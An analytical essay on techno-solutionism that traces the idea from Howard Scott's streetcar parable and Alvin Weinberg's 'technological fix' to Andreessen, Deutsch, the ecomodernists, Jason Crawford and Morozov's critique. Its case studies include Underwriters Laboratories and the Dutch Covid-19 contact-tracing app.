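# Techno-solutionism: the belief that technology can solve the problems it helped create

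## What techno-solutionism means and where the idea came from

Techno-solutionism is the belief that technology can solve social and environmental problems, including those that earlier technology helped to create. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated it boldly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that there is "no material problem", whether nature or technology created it, "that cannot be solved with more technology". He credits electric light with solving darkness, the Green Revolution (the high-yield crops that spread from the 1960s) with solving starvation, vaccines with solving pandemics, and the internet with solving isolation. Most people who use the word techno-solutionism mean it as a criticism, but it is also a neutral name for the belief, which is at least a century old.

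### The streetcar without a platform

In 1919 Howard Scott, a self-taught engineer, co-founded the Technical Alliance and became its public voice. Its seventeen or so members, among them the economist Thorstein Veblen, held that technical experts, not politicians and financiers, could solve the problems of modern society. The historian Sean Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, traces the group's favourite story to an interview that Scott gave a New York newspaper in 1921. The reporter asked whether Scott's new order would first have to change human nature. Scott answered with the example of streetcars, whose passengers used to ride on the dangerous open platforms at the ends of the cars. Operators put up signs, the authorities passed ordinances and policemen stepped in, but the platforms stayed as crowded as before until engineers built cars without them.

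Johnston questions whether the engineers deserve the credit. Enclosed platforms had begun to appear in the 1890s and automatic doors in the 1910s, so the change Scott described in 1921 had been slow and was nearly complete. The story also leaves out that engineers had designed the dangerous open platforms. Two scholars of technology, Sætra and Selinger, call this omission convenient in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (2024).

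Scott told the story for decades. During the Depression his circle won national attention, and in 1933 he and a few followers incorporated it as Technocracy Inc., which opened chapters across the United States and Canada and hung a poster of the two streetcars in its meeting halls. Every later printing of the poster that Johnston found has two captions swapped by mistake, and he infers that people absorbed the picture without analysing it. Members applied the example far beyond streetcars. One wrote in 1946 that America could end most of its crime by making crimes impossible and unnecessary to commit. The streetcar is a weak model for crime. A streetcar company owned the car and could rebuild it, and passengers had no reason to fight the new design, but burglars do have a reason to fight designs meant to stop them.

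### Weinberg's technological fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the idea its name and its best argument. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government lab in Tennessee that grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found no evidence that Weinberg had read the technocrats before he reached a similar view. A week of riots in August 1965 in Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, prompted this view. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science assistant that riots seemed to come at the hottest time of year, and that air conditioners in slum homes might make them rarer while deeper changes took effect. Four days later he sent the head of California's riot inquiry a price of $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings, or about $270 each.

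Weinberg's evidence was a correlation that the geographer Ellsworth Huntington had reported between hot weather and riots in India. This correlation cannot show that heat causes riots, let alone that cooling a flat would outweigh anger about police violence and poverty. Weinberg half knew this, and in a letter that autumn he called the scheme "superficial and possibly heartless" but added that it just might work.

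*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society. The usual solution, which Weinberg called social engineering, is to persuade or force all of them to act differently, such as by having fewer children, driving more carefully, or giving up racial prejudice. A technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. Engineers can also judge fairly easily whether a reactor or a rocket is feasible, whereas nobody can say exactly when a city counts as renewed. Weinberg therefore asked whether a social problem could be replaced with a technical one. A technological fix, in his sense, is a device that removes a social problem, or makes it more tractable, without requiring people to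 change their attitudes.

The intrauterine device shows the logic most clearly. A woman on the contraceptive pill has to stay motivated every day, and a lapse can undo months of effort. A doctor fits an intrauterine device once, so it replaces hundreds of decisions a year with one. Weinberg conceded, though, that it meets only part of the problem where men measure their manliness by the number of their children. His example for war was the hydrogen bomb. He argued that centuries of Christian teaching had not made men peaceful, but the bomb worked on their instinct for self-preservation without changing their morals. In the same essay he put the air conditioners among the "really fanciful" fixes, but in private he was more serious about them, and by early 1968 he was lobbying the Johnson administration for air-conditioned low-income housing.

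Weinberg's case for technological fixes was moral as well as practical. In his example, the social engineer wants people in dry Southern California to use less water or to stay in the Midwest. The technologist asks what right anyone has to forbid green lawns and swimming pools if nuclear plants can desalinate seawater. On this view, using technology this way respects what people want, and that argument holds even if people could easily be persuaded to change.

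Weinberg was also franker about the limits of his idea than many later enthusiasts. Technical solutions, he wrote, tend to be "incomplete and metastable" (stable only until something disturbs them) and to replace one social problem with another. The peace kept by the bomb was fragile because an aggressor still had the advantage and the gap between rich and poor nations remained. To strengthen it, he proposed more technology, in the form of shelters and nuclear desalination. Even so, his answer to the question in his title was that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it gives the social engineer more options and more time.

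Critics objected most strongly to Weinberg's view that mass production had made poverty tractable. In 1975 the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, whose reply Johnston quotes, accepted that safer cars and polio vaccine were sensible fixes because they fit values that people already hold. But they objected that poverty also consists of relative deprivation and rising expectations, and that a larger supply of goods need not reduce either. This is a good objection to using technological fixes for problems like poverty, but it doesn't apply where a device suits what people already want.

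By then Weinberg's own position was shifting. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, says that technology may itself cause the problem, as cars cause road deaths, and that societies end up adding fixes on top of fixes, creating what he called a "band-aid society". He still defended technological fixes over social remedies, which he argued also have side effects and take people's time. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which the United States had adopted to save oil, probably saved 10,000 lives a year, but a more efficient car would have saved the oil without slowing anyone down.

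He developed the argument further using nuclear power, his own field. He used an estimate that a pressurised-water reactor had a 5 in 100,000 chance of melting down in any year. With 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every two centuries, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, which he considered possible if the world came to run mostly on nuclear energy, it would mean one every two years. Engineers would therefore have to keep making reactors safer as their number grew. He thought engineering alone would not be enough, because the spread of nuclear weapons called for political arrangements and the radioactive material called for institutions that would last for centuries. His model for such institutions was the body of professionals who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

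### How "solutionism" became an insult

The newer word has a separate history, which Sætra and Selinger have pieced together, partly from Johnston's work. In 1957 the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that the new conservatives of his day rejected "solutionism" along with utopianism. Two years later, in a book on working with people, Edward Hodnet warned against it as "flabby optimism" that every difficulty has a simple answer. Daniel Fox came closest to the present meaning in a 1963 book on philanthropy and art museums, where he used "technocratic solutionism" for the habit of insisting on technical solutions even when the problem is a conflict of ideas, values and interests. The word could also be used favorably, as when D. P. Baker, writing about school libraries in 1984, meant by it only the belief that every problem has a solution.

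Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, took the term from architecture and urban planning and made it famous in 2013 with *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He used it pejoratively for treating every social situation as a problem with a computable answer. Weinberg had wanted government laboratories to supply the fixes, while Morozov was criticizing private firms and their apps. Since then many writers have used "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" interchangeably, usually dismissively.

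### Electric cars and sensor-run cities

Sætra and Selinger think this loose usage is harmful because a word that already implies a judgment lets people skip the argument for it. They propose neutral definitions based on what happens to people's habits. A techno-fix is a technological remedy for a social problem that needs little political power or economic incentive to change individual behaviour and leaves social norms as they are. Techno-solutionism, in their sense, aims to change those norms. It is the technological form of a general confidence that human reason can overcome social obstacles, typically by changing how people live, and it draws on "Promethean optimism" about science and engineering.

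Electric cars, one of their examples, are a fix. The driver keeps the same commute, roads and suburb, and the main change is under the bonnet. A fully sensor-run city belongs in the other category. Its planners would collect data on traffic, services and social relations, and use it to manage the community and create new forms of community. The plan is intended to change how residents live. Politically, the electric car preserves existing arrangements, while the sensor-run city is a programme of reform, even when its sponsors present it as neutral engineering.

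*The Future for Fixing* (Johnston, 2020) classes smart cities as technological fixes because of how promoters present them: as simple and clever, with named beneficiaries, little attention to possible harms and a large role for experts. Johnston's classification and Sætra and Selinger's can both be right, since "smart city" covers many devices, and Sætra and Selinger's test works better on a particular scheme than on the general label. A streetlight that dims after a pedestrian has passed doesn't require anyone to do anything and is a fix by either test. London's cameras, which detect cars entering the centre so that the city can charge their drivers, fall outside Sætra and Selinger's definition because they rely on an economic incentive to change behaviour.

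In its wider, everyday sense, techno-solutionism covers both the expectation that electric cars will deal with exhaust fumes and the wish to have sensors run the city. People who hold these views share a confidence in technology but disagree about how much of ordinary life should change.

### In what sense the belief is an ideology

An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how society works, so confidence in one device does not qualify. Andreessen's version does, because he joins his claim about technology to claims about economic growth, free markets and the failure of central planning. Fortune (2023) described his manifesto as "a political-economic tract" more than anything else. Scott would have rejected the label for himself. He maintained that engineers were "no more radical than a yardstick", but his proposal to do away with both capitalist economics and politics was itself highly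 political.

Critics usually mean something harsher, a set of beliefs that serves the interests of those who spread it. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, as described in Johnston (2018), *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, argued that enthusiasm for technological fixes favours current ways of life and the economic interests behind them, because it determines in advance which remedies count as reasonable. Morozov later used the phrase "digital neoliberalism" for recasting social problems so that a product sold for profit becomes the answer. Naess's criticism fits the electric car better than the sensor-run city, whose promoters want to disrupt current ways of life. Morozov's criticism fits either when it is sold for profit.

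Sætra and Selinger reply that outsiders can rarely know an entrepreneur's motives, and that self-interested people sometimes bring about useful change. They are right to keep the accusation of self-interest out of the definition. A venture capitalist gains when people expect technology to solve their problems, which is a reason to check the claim carefully but does not make it false.

### The strong claim and the modest claim

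Andreessen claims that more technology can solve every material problem, whatever caused it. People often defend this with examples that support only a more modest claim, that societies can usually solve the problems technology causes if they combine technical work with law, education and custom. Weinberg's view in 1978 was close to the modest claim. He expected better reactors, and he also wanted institutions as durable as the dike system to look after them.

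The two claims need different evidence. A single material problem that no technology could solve would refute the strong claim. But Andreessen sets no date, so a defender can always answer that the right invention has yet to arrive, and the delay matters a great deal when the problem does harm in the meantime. He also leaves "material" vague, and his list of solved problems includes isolation, which is not obviously a material one. Because the modest claim is about what "usually" happens, testing it requires a count of successes and failures. But law, education and custom cover so much that a defender could credit almost any success to them. A fair test has to determine, in each case, which part of the remedy solved the problem.

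Scott's streetcar shows why that is harder than it sounds. He presented it as a victory of design over law, but somebody had to decide to replace or refit the old cars, and somebody had to pay. In 1966 Weinberg conceded to his critics that putting any fix into effect takes a social act, such as persuading the woman to accept the device the first time or voting to fund the air conditioners.

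## The case for answering technology's problems with more technology

Andreessen's manifesto is the best-known recent defence of the belief. He argues that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of resources has sharp limits, he says, so only technology can keep an economy growing forever. He also believes that everything good depends on growth, including the money for research and welfare, so slowing technology down would harm these too.

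Some people object that the gains go to a few rich founders. Andreessen answers with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the economic value it produces. The rest goes to everyone else, so he calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But the estimate covers only how people share the gains, not the harm to those who neither made nor bought the product, such as people living downwind of a power station.

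Andreessen argues that advanced societies clean up the environmental damage they cause and stagnant ones do not. He wants the thousand nuclear plants that President Nixon called for in 1973, and he notes that carbon emissions per American are lower than they were a century ago. But the American population has about tripled in that time, and the climate responds to total emissions. His example of environmental ruin is the Aral Sea, which shrank because Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton in an enormous engineering scheme. This is evidence against central planning, which Andreessen also opposes, but not evidence that the Soviet Union had too little technology.

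He expects AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver", to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and he calls the deaths that slower development would fail to prevent "a form of murder". He counts the lives a new technology could save but not the deaths it could cause if companies released it too early.

### Why the problems never run out

The manifesto closes with a line from the British physicist David Deutsch about a "duty to be optimistic", and Andreessen lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has a more careful argument that rests on physics and says little about markets. He holds that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance can stop people from doing it. *The Bright Side*, an excerpt from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, applies this to disease. A sick person is a physical object,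 and no law of physics forbids turning it into the same person in good health. So a cure must be possible, except for some kinds of brain damage, and doctors only have to find it. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils, including war, come from a lack of knowledge.

He also believes that problems will keep coming. In a TED talk, Deutsch (2005) proposed carving two sentences in stone: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". He argued that precautions work only against dangers someone has foreseen, so a society also needs to be able to repair damage. He compared this to medicine, which does more than teach people who have been punched on the nose how to avoid the next punch. For global warming, he wanted more work on ways to cool the planet, such as mirrors in space, and on ways to live with higher temperatures.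 He later told Horgan that emission cuts should come third, after geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and protecting people from the effects of warming.

Deutsch also holds that every solution creates new problems, just as every scientific answer raises new questions. On this view, a harmful side effect does not prove that the original invention was a mistake. Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history of technology, takes up the idea in his serialised *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he argues that progress continues as long as the new problem is better to have than the old one and can be solved in turn.

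Deutsch calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success": people fail because they did not know enough in time. He tells the story of a prisoner who postpones his execution for a year by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. The prisoner reasons that by then the king might die, he might die himself, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that he might escape, learn a conjuring trick or persuade the king to repeal the law he broke. The prisoner is right to bargain for the year, but he may still be executed at the end of it. Horgan (2025), in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, complains that the outlook is "too easily reducible to slogans". Andreessen's use of it supports this criticism, because he repeats the duty to be optimistic but leaves out the warning that people may not learn enough in time.

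### Using technology to leave nature alone

Ecomodernists argue that technology can protect nature by reducing how much land people use. Eighteen scholars, scientists and campaigners set out this case in the Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015). They share the traditional environmentalist aim of shrinking humanity's impact on nature but reject the aim of living in harmony with it, because they think people who rely directly on nature deplete it. Families who cook with firewood cut down forests, and people who eat bush meat hunt species to local extinction. In the late Pleistocene, no more than one or two million people hunted most of North America's large mammals to extinction. Intensive farms, dense cities, desalination plants and nuclear reactors supply the same needs from much less land, so people can leave the rest alone.

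The ecomodernists call this separation decoupling. It is relative when environmental damage grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute when total damage falls while the economy grows. Their best evidence is that the land needed to grow food and animal feed for an average person halved in the fifty years from the mid-1960s. But world population more than doubled over the same period, so total cropland cannot have fallen much, if at all, which is closer to relative decoupling than to absolute. This is still a large achievement, since feeding seven billion people at 1965 yields would have meant clearing far more forest and grassland. New England is a regional example of absolute decoupling, with woods covering about 80% of the land, up from 50% in the late nineteenth century. But a region that imports its food can regrow its forests at the expense of land elsewhere.

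The ecomodernists' view of climate change is close to Andreessen's. They call it "fundamentally a technological challenge", arguing that even drastic limits on consumption per person would not cut emissions enough. In 2015 they thought that nuclear fission was the only existing zero-carbon technology able to power most of a modern economy, and that most renewables would take up too much land. They made an exception for solar power, provided that panels and storage improved. Otherwise sympathetic critics, in a response published by the World Economic Forum (2015), called the omission of wind power "decidedly un-pragmatic". Since then solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, while new reactors in Europe and the United States have stayed expensive. The innovation the ecomodernists hoped for has therefore come mostly outside nuclear power, the technology they favoured.

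### Safety work as a kind of progress

Crawford calls himself a solutionist, using the word approvingly, but rejects techno-solutionism. He founded the Roots of Progress Institute and is a leading voice in the progress movement, whose members study how science and industry advance and want more of both. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a conversation with Crawford, Collier traces the movement to Californian technology workers and policy-minded economists. Crawford finished serialising his manifesto in October 2025, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version as a book.

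Crawford uses "solutionism" to mean taking a problem seriously and then working hard to solve it. He contrasts solutionists with complacent optimists, who deny the problem, and defeatists, who deny that anyone can solve it. His model is the chemist William Crookes, whose 1898 speech he retells in *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*. Crookes warned that, at the yields of the time, the world's demand for wheat would outrun supply after 1931. Higher yields would need 12 million tons of nitrate fertiliser a year, and the Chilean deposits, the only large source, exported 1.2 million. He called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process by 1913, and it now supplies over 99% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

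Crookes was wrong about the date. The world harvest of 1931 set a record, and the increase came more from extra acreage than from better yields, partly because tractors had made poor land worth ploughing. This is awkward for ecomodernists, since a labour-saving machine led farmers to use more land.

Crawford defines techno-solutionism as the belief that every problem has a technological solution, and he thinks it is wrong. Seat belts, air bags and divided highways made roads safer, but so did driving lessons, licences and campaigns against drunk driving. He objects, though, that people usually describe engineers as causing problems and activists and lawmakers as solving them. He wants people to credit the technical work of making things safe.

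His main example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation. Open flames had always started fires, so people welcomed electricity as a safer source of light. But insurers had to pay for fires in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to faulty products and installations, such as exposed wiring and unsafe heating elements. One insurance executive recalled that petroleum had caused terrible fires in the 1850s, until people understood it well enough to write rules for handling it. He saw no reason they could not do the same for electricity.

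The fire insurers sponsored UL to work out and enforce such rules. Its engineers measured the copper, rubber and cotton in electric wire, bent it and stretched it, and put it in water to see whether current leaked. They also tested for misuse, including by "mischievous boys" who might poke small objects into a machine. A toaster meant to sell for ten cents, tested on a pine board with asbestos in place of bread, was in flames within six minutes. Besides testing the samples that manufacturers sent in, UL's staff bought goods on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers would pay noticeably more for a product with the UL label, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923 UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year.

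Arson now causes more fires than electrical appliances do, according to Crawford. But his figures for UL count tests and labels, so they don't show how many fires UL prevented or how much of the improvement came from wiring codes and better materials. The case was also unusually favourable because insurers, a wealthy industry, lost money on every fire and had an immediate reason to find the cause. Burned buildings are also hard to overlook. Nobody had a similar reason to pay for clean exhaust, and carmakers fitted catalytic converters only after clean air laws forced them to cut emissions.

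### Regulation and the strong claim

UL, a private organisation funded by insurers, fits Andreessen's faith in markets. But its work was "risk management", which he includes in a list of bad ideas that he says have demoralised society for six decades, along with "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle" (roughly, the rule that people should hold back from something potentially harmful until they know it is safe). He mentions regulation only as "regulatory capture", where companies bend official rules to their own advantage. The economist Joshua Gans objects that technology improves when pessimists challenge it, so a society of only techno-optimists would probably be disappointed by its technology. UL's engineers challenged technology in this way as their job.

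Crawford gives regulators a larger role, and drug testing is his clearest case. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in the United States before officials tracked down the remaining supplies. The next year Congress required companies to test drugs for safety. The law did not specify how, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration spent two decades working out which species to use, how many animals to test and for how long. Testing delays good drugs as well as bad ones, and some patients die waiting. If Andreessen's argument about AI held for medicines, those years of testing would have been a form of murder. Crawford still denies that testing slowed progress, because the goal is better health and getting new drugs faster is only one way to achieve it.

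Regulation can also improve engineering. A chemical engineer, commenting on an essay by the political scientist Dave Karpf, remembered fearing that the safety rules that followed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India would make chemical manufacturing almost impossible. In time, the engineer wrote, the rules "made us better engineers". One person's memory is weak evidence, but it fits the drug example, in which a legal requirement came before the technical knowledge.

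The ecomodernists ask more of governments than Crawford does. They want public research, subsidies to bring new technologies to market, and rules against environmental hazards. They object when people equate modernisation with corporate power or free-market policy, and they write that "Technological progress is not inevitable". Even fast decoupling would not be enough, they say, without a political movement for wilderness, because somebody has to decide that spared land should stay wild.

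Deutsch is more reluctant than Crawford to halt research. Crawford praises the biologists who called for a pause on certain genetic experiments until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at Asilomar, California, in 1975. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new abilities, possibly dangerous ones, to study it. Deutsch would not stop research over what scientists might discover, though he might work on laboratory security first. He granted that a temporary halt could be reasonable in principle, but he distrusted any rule that made all laboratories stop.

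Of these writers, only Andreessen makes the strong claim, that more technology can solve every material problem. Crawford and the ecomodernists hold versions of the modest one. Deutsch is harder to place because he thinks knowledge will cure "all evils", not only material problems, but he includes political and moral knowledge as well as engineering. The prisoner who talks the king into repealing the law, for example, solves his problem without technology.

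### What a record of solved problems can prove

Crawford gives the fullest version of the argument from history in *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*. He writes that people who forecast stagnation always pick out a problem and assume that nobody will solve it, and that over the long run their forecasts have done worse than blind optimism. People kept finding new oil fields, antibiotics and varieties of wheat. He gives two reasons to expect this to continue. First, there are many things nobody has tried. Chemists could in principle make more than 10<sup>60</sup> small molecules, while the large databases list about 10<sup>8</sup>. Second, people can use their understanding to search these possibilities without testing them all. Biologists, for example, made a wine yeast that removes a sour acid by itself, because they knew which bacterial gene to give it.

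The number of untried possibilities does not show that a solution is among them. There are countless possible designs for a machine, and none of them will produce perpetual motion. Deutsch allows for this by exempting whatever the laws of physics forbid, but for most hard problems nobody knows beforehand whether those laws forbid a solution cheap and quick enough to be useful.

The historical record is also biased because the people who compile it belong to societies that survived. Deutsch himself says that most civilisations that have ever existed are gone. Shortly before each collapse, a list of the problems that civilisation had solved would also have looked encouraging.

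Solutions can also come too late, and Deutsch's argument does little to address this. He writes that for any evil, either the laws of physics forbid removing it in the time and with the resources available, or there is a way to do it. That is true of every problem, including those that kill people before anyone finds the answer. The laws of physics already allowed antibiotics in 1900, but patients still died of infections that a later doctor could have cured in a week. The economics writer Noah Smith, an optimist, says in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that important discoveries have probably become more expensive to find. If he is right, solutions may take longer to arrive than they used to. Deutsch blames the slowdown in research on academic culture, which he thinks people can fix.

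The idea of progress as a series of better problems also depends on how quickly the harm shrinks. If each solution leaves a new problem half as harmful as the last, all the later problems together never do more harm than the first, but if each new problem is as harmful as the one before, the total keeps rising for as long as the series lasts. A bigger problem can still be an improvement if people solve it sooner, so the speed of solutions matters as much as the size of the problems. Fertiliser now feeds billions of people, but nitrogen running off fields creates dead zones in places like the Gulf of Mexico. This is a serious problem, though so far a much better one than famine.

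Nuclear weapons are harder to judge. The hydrogen bomb, Weinberg's fix for war, may have made fighting between great powers less likely, but it also made the worst possible war far worse. Whether that is a better problem depends on how much weight people give to an unlikely catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a jar. Most are white and harmless, but one may be black, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. Deutsch told Patel that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge brings new protection, though he admitted the next ball could still be black. Some inventions, such as vaccines, do provide that protection. Others help attackers as much as defenders, and the economist Tyler Cowen had argued to Patel that destroying things is becoming much cheaper than building them.

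Deutsch replied to Cowen that people have become safer throughout history. He said that plagues no longer kill a third of the population and that an approaching asteroid would now mean only higher taxes. Those are natural dangers, but Cowen was worried about weapons. Deutsch said of weapons that even a deliberate attempt to devastate the whole world would leave survivors, who "would resolve never to do that again".

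## The objection that solutionists misdescribe the problem

Evgeny Morozov's objection concerns situations where people disagree about what the problem is, or whether there is one at all. In an excerpt from *To Save Everything, Click Here* that Policy Options published, he writes that the contentious thing about solutionists, a word he uses pejoratively, is "their very definition of the problem itself", not their remedy. By contrast, when William Crookes warned of a wheat shortage in 1898, he knew that solving it would take more nitrogen fertiliser than Chile could export, and the insurers who paid for electrical fires knew they wanted fewer fires.

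Many critics simply object to the belief that technology is always the solution, which the American data journalist Meredith Broussard calls "technochauvinism". *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) points out that such critics question the tool and take the problem as given. Morozov questions how the problem is described. He quotes the design theorist Michael Dobbins, who wrote that solutionism reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked".

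### How the question changes

Morozov's main example is online university courses. Start-ups had begun to teach hundreds of thousands of students at once, with no personal contact with the lecturers. Morozov argues that the start-ups treated education as the delivery of information because software is good at delivering lectures and facts. By that standard, a course succeeds if many people finish it at low cost. But the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, whom Morozov quotes, holds that education is training in how to use information and ideas, which a count of completed courses does not measure. Morozov writes that by the time solutionists have solved a problem, it has become "something else entirely", and nobody remembers what they originally wanted.

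Marking changed in the same way. Coursera, one of the start-ups, averaged the letter grades that five random fellow students gave a piece of work. Adam Falk, the president of Williams College, objected that this was not equivalent to a professor's detailed response. He cited research at Williams that found face-to-face contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than their subject or grades. This correlation is weak evidence that the contact caused the success, because it comes from one small college and keen students probably seek out their professors anyway.

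Morozov also worries about money. He grants that online and traditional teaching could ideally exist side by side, but he argues that cost-conscious university administrators will tend to choose whatever produces the most graduates per dollar, so a cheap fix can draw support away from more demanding reforms. Only figures from universities that adopted the courses could confirm this prediction about budgets.

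### The Dutch contact-tracing app

Siffels and Sharon, two philosophers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, traced a change of this kind in the policy documents, ministers' letters and parliamentary debates about a Covid-19 app, the Coronamelder, from April to December 2020. They then talked to people who had worked on the app.

Contact tracers ask infected people who they have met and then warn those contacts. The 25 regional health services responsible for this in the Netherlands could not keep up in April 2020. The government saw the shortage of tracers as a main obstacle to ending the lockdown, so it had good reason to consider automation. Carrigan (2020) admits in *Solutionism and Covid-19* that he had not realised how much labour proper tracing takes, and asks whether a weakened state could manage so many contractors even if it wanted to hire them.

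On 7 April the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced that apps would support the health services' normal work, which surprised even the services' directors. The government had identified a real shortage, but it chose an app before finding out what the tracers needed from one. On 13 April, 61 scholars and other experts published a letter asking the government to state which problems it wanted to solve and to keep open the option of having no app.

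The ministry then invited companies to show their prototypes at a public event on 18 and 19 April. Because the ministry had asked for apps, it could not use the event to compare them with other remedies. The moderator asked the director of the health services what an app could do that the services couldn't. He answered that it could warn people immediately and reach strangers, such as someone at the next table in a restaurant. Within about a month, officials were describing these extra benefits as the app's main purpose.

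Google and Apple made it harder to return to the original aim when they required apps using their shared contact-tracing software to store data on people's phones and not in a central database. This protected privacy, but the app could not pass personal details to the tracers and so could not take over any of their work. It also could not show officials where infections were clustering, which had been another hope in April.

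The measure of success changed too. In April de Jonge said the government would have to get 60% of the population to use the app. In September he refused to set a figure, saying they should start using it and then see how effective it was. By November only 22.5% had downloaded it. His evaluation relied on a different number. Of the people who asked for a test and said the app had alerted them, 99.8% had not yet heard from the health services. He took this as a sign that the app was faster, and for those people it probably was. But the figure would also be high if the tracers were too busy to call anyone, which was the original problem, and it does not show how many infections the app prevented.

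Meanwhile the public debate focused on privacy and where apps should store their data. In May the ministry's own advisory committee complained that the requirements seemed to lead towards one specific kind of app. De Jonge replied by presenting the new purpose as the original one, and the committee adopted it nine days later. A panel that the ministry had asked for an ethical analysis considered how much extra work the app might create for the tracers and when such an app would be effective, but not whether an app was the right remedy. Many people later praised the resulting app as a model of ethical design.

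Morozov had foreseen this in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll about his book. He said that lawyers and philosophers like to discuss how to build an ethical algorithm, which lets them avoid asking whether anyone should build it.

The tracers needed help collecting contacts. In October 2020 the idea returned as a second app, which the health services developed themselves. People who tested positive could use it to enter their contacts, so that staff had less to record. It came out about nine months after the Coronamelder, which had cost €23 million, and attracted far less attention and investment. Siffels and Sharon call the shortage of tracers an "orphan problem", one that officials abandoned because it no longer fitted their solution. They add that years of budget cuts, which no app could have reversed, had helped cause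 the shortage.

Siffels and Sharon go too far when they say that slow tracing was not a problem until the app came along. Covid-19 patients could infect others before they had symptoms, as the advisory committee noted, so faster warnings were worth having. Governments also often work out their aims and methods together, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959. Siffels and Sharon reply that in this case the app stayed fixed while the aim changed to fit it. The best evidence for their reading is that the government kept the idea of an app and changed the aim when none of the prototypes at the public event met its demands.

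### Faults that may be virtues

Morozov makes a more radical claim, that much of what solutionists want to remove is good. He says that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are often "virtues in disguise", in politics as well as in everyday life. Sleep is one of his examples. Once bedroom sensors can record light, noise and temperature, people who used to just sleep start to treat it as a performance to optimise. The example works for people who slept well enough before the sensors, but people with insomnia already had a problem.

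Santa Monica, California, installed parking meters that reset when a car leaves, so the next driver can't use the remaining minutes. The city had treated unused time as waste. Morozov would let the departing driver decide whether to leave the remaining time to a stranger or to the city, and might add statistics about who parks there, so that drivers think about what causes the parking problem. In her New Atlantis review, *The Imperfectionist*, Christine Rosen doubts that this would make anyone more thoughtful about anything else. She says that most people want convenience, and asks why designers, rather than families or local communities, should be making people more caring.

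Her criticism raises a difficulty for Morozov, because his meter also depends on a choice about what the problem is. He treats parking as a chance for civic education because he values that, just as the city treated it as a matter of revenue and turnover. Siffels and Sharon accept that every description of a problem involves such choices. They ask governments to make them carefully, after comparing several descriptions and remedies.

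Sætra and Selinger raise the same difficulty for Morozov. People can expect the same results from a technology and still disagree about whether those results are desirable. What looks like a wrong diagnosis may also be a new idea that is hard to grasp because it challenges current thinking. For example, some people hoped early on that Facebook would reduce prejudice by making communication easier. Morozov thinks this misdescribes old hostilities, which have political and economic causes. A supporter could reply that misunderstanding is one of several causes, and the one a website can address.

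Their objections to using a word that already implies a judgment, and to guessing at motives, also apply to Morozov. But respect for different values shields people from criticism only if they are open about what they want. The Dutch government failed to meet a standard it had set itself, and people can see that without sharing Morozov's values.

Critics can also misdescribe the people they criticise. Morozov's book attacks the Quantified Self movement, whose members record data about their own bodies and habits, for reducing a life to numbers. Schüll had spent time with them and found that most were playful and reflective and kept questioning their own measurements. When she asked whether he was missing something by ignoring what they did, Morozov said he would never spend time with them because "I can't stand them!" He conceded that doing so would have made his account subtler. *Tech Criticism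 and Its Discontents*, in Nieman Reports, quotes a similar complaint from the journalist Alexis Madrigal: "Examining ideology is important. But so is understanding practice."

### Whether this is a conservative argument

Morozov defends inefficiency and warns against reform, which can make him sound like a conservative, a charge he discusses himself. The social theorist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* that critics of progressive reforms usually rely on one of three arguments: that the reform will make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something people have already won (jeopardy). Morozov admits to using all three. His worry that cheap online courses will undermine universities is a jeopardy argument, and the Dutch fear that an app might give overworked tracers more to do is a perversity argument.

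Evgeny Morozov says he is not a conservative, because he does not recommend inaction. He agrees that climate change, obesity and falling trust in politics need immediate action, and wants responses more ambitious than Silicon Valley's. He also lists predecessors with very different politics, including Ivan Illich, who attacked professional schooling and medicine, Jane Jacobs, who attacked urban planners, and Friedrich Hayek, who attacked central planning.

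That answers the charge about his politics, but Hirschman's work raises a second difficulty. Opponents used these arguments against universal suffrage and the welfare state, so they are easy to make against almost any reform, including good ones. A critic who uses one against a particular tool needs evidence that this tool will backfire, fail or do damage elsewhere.

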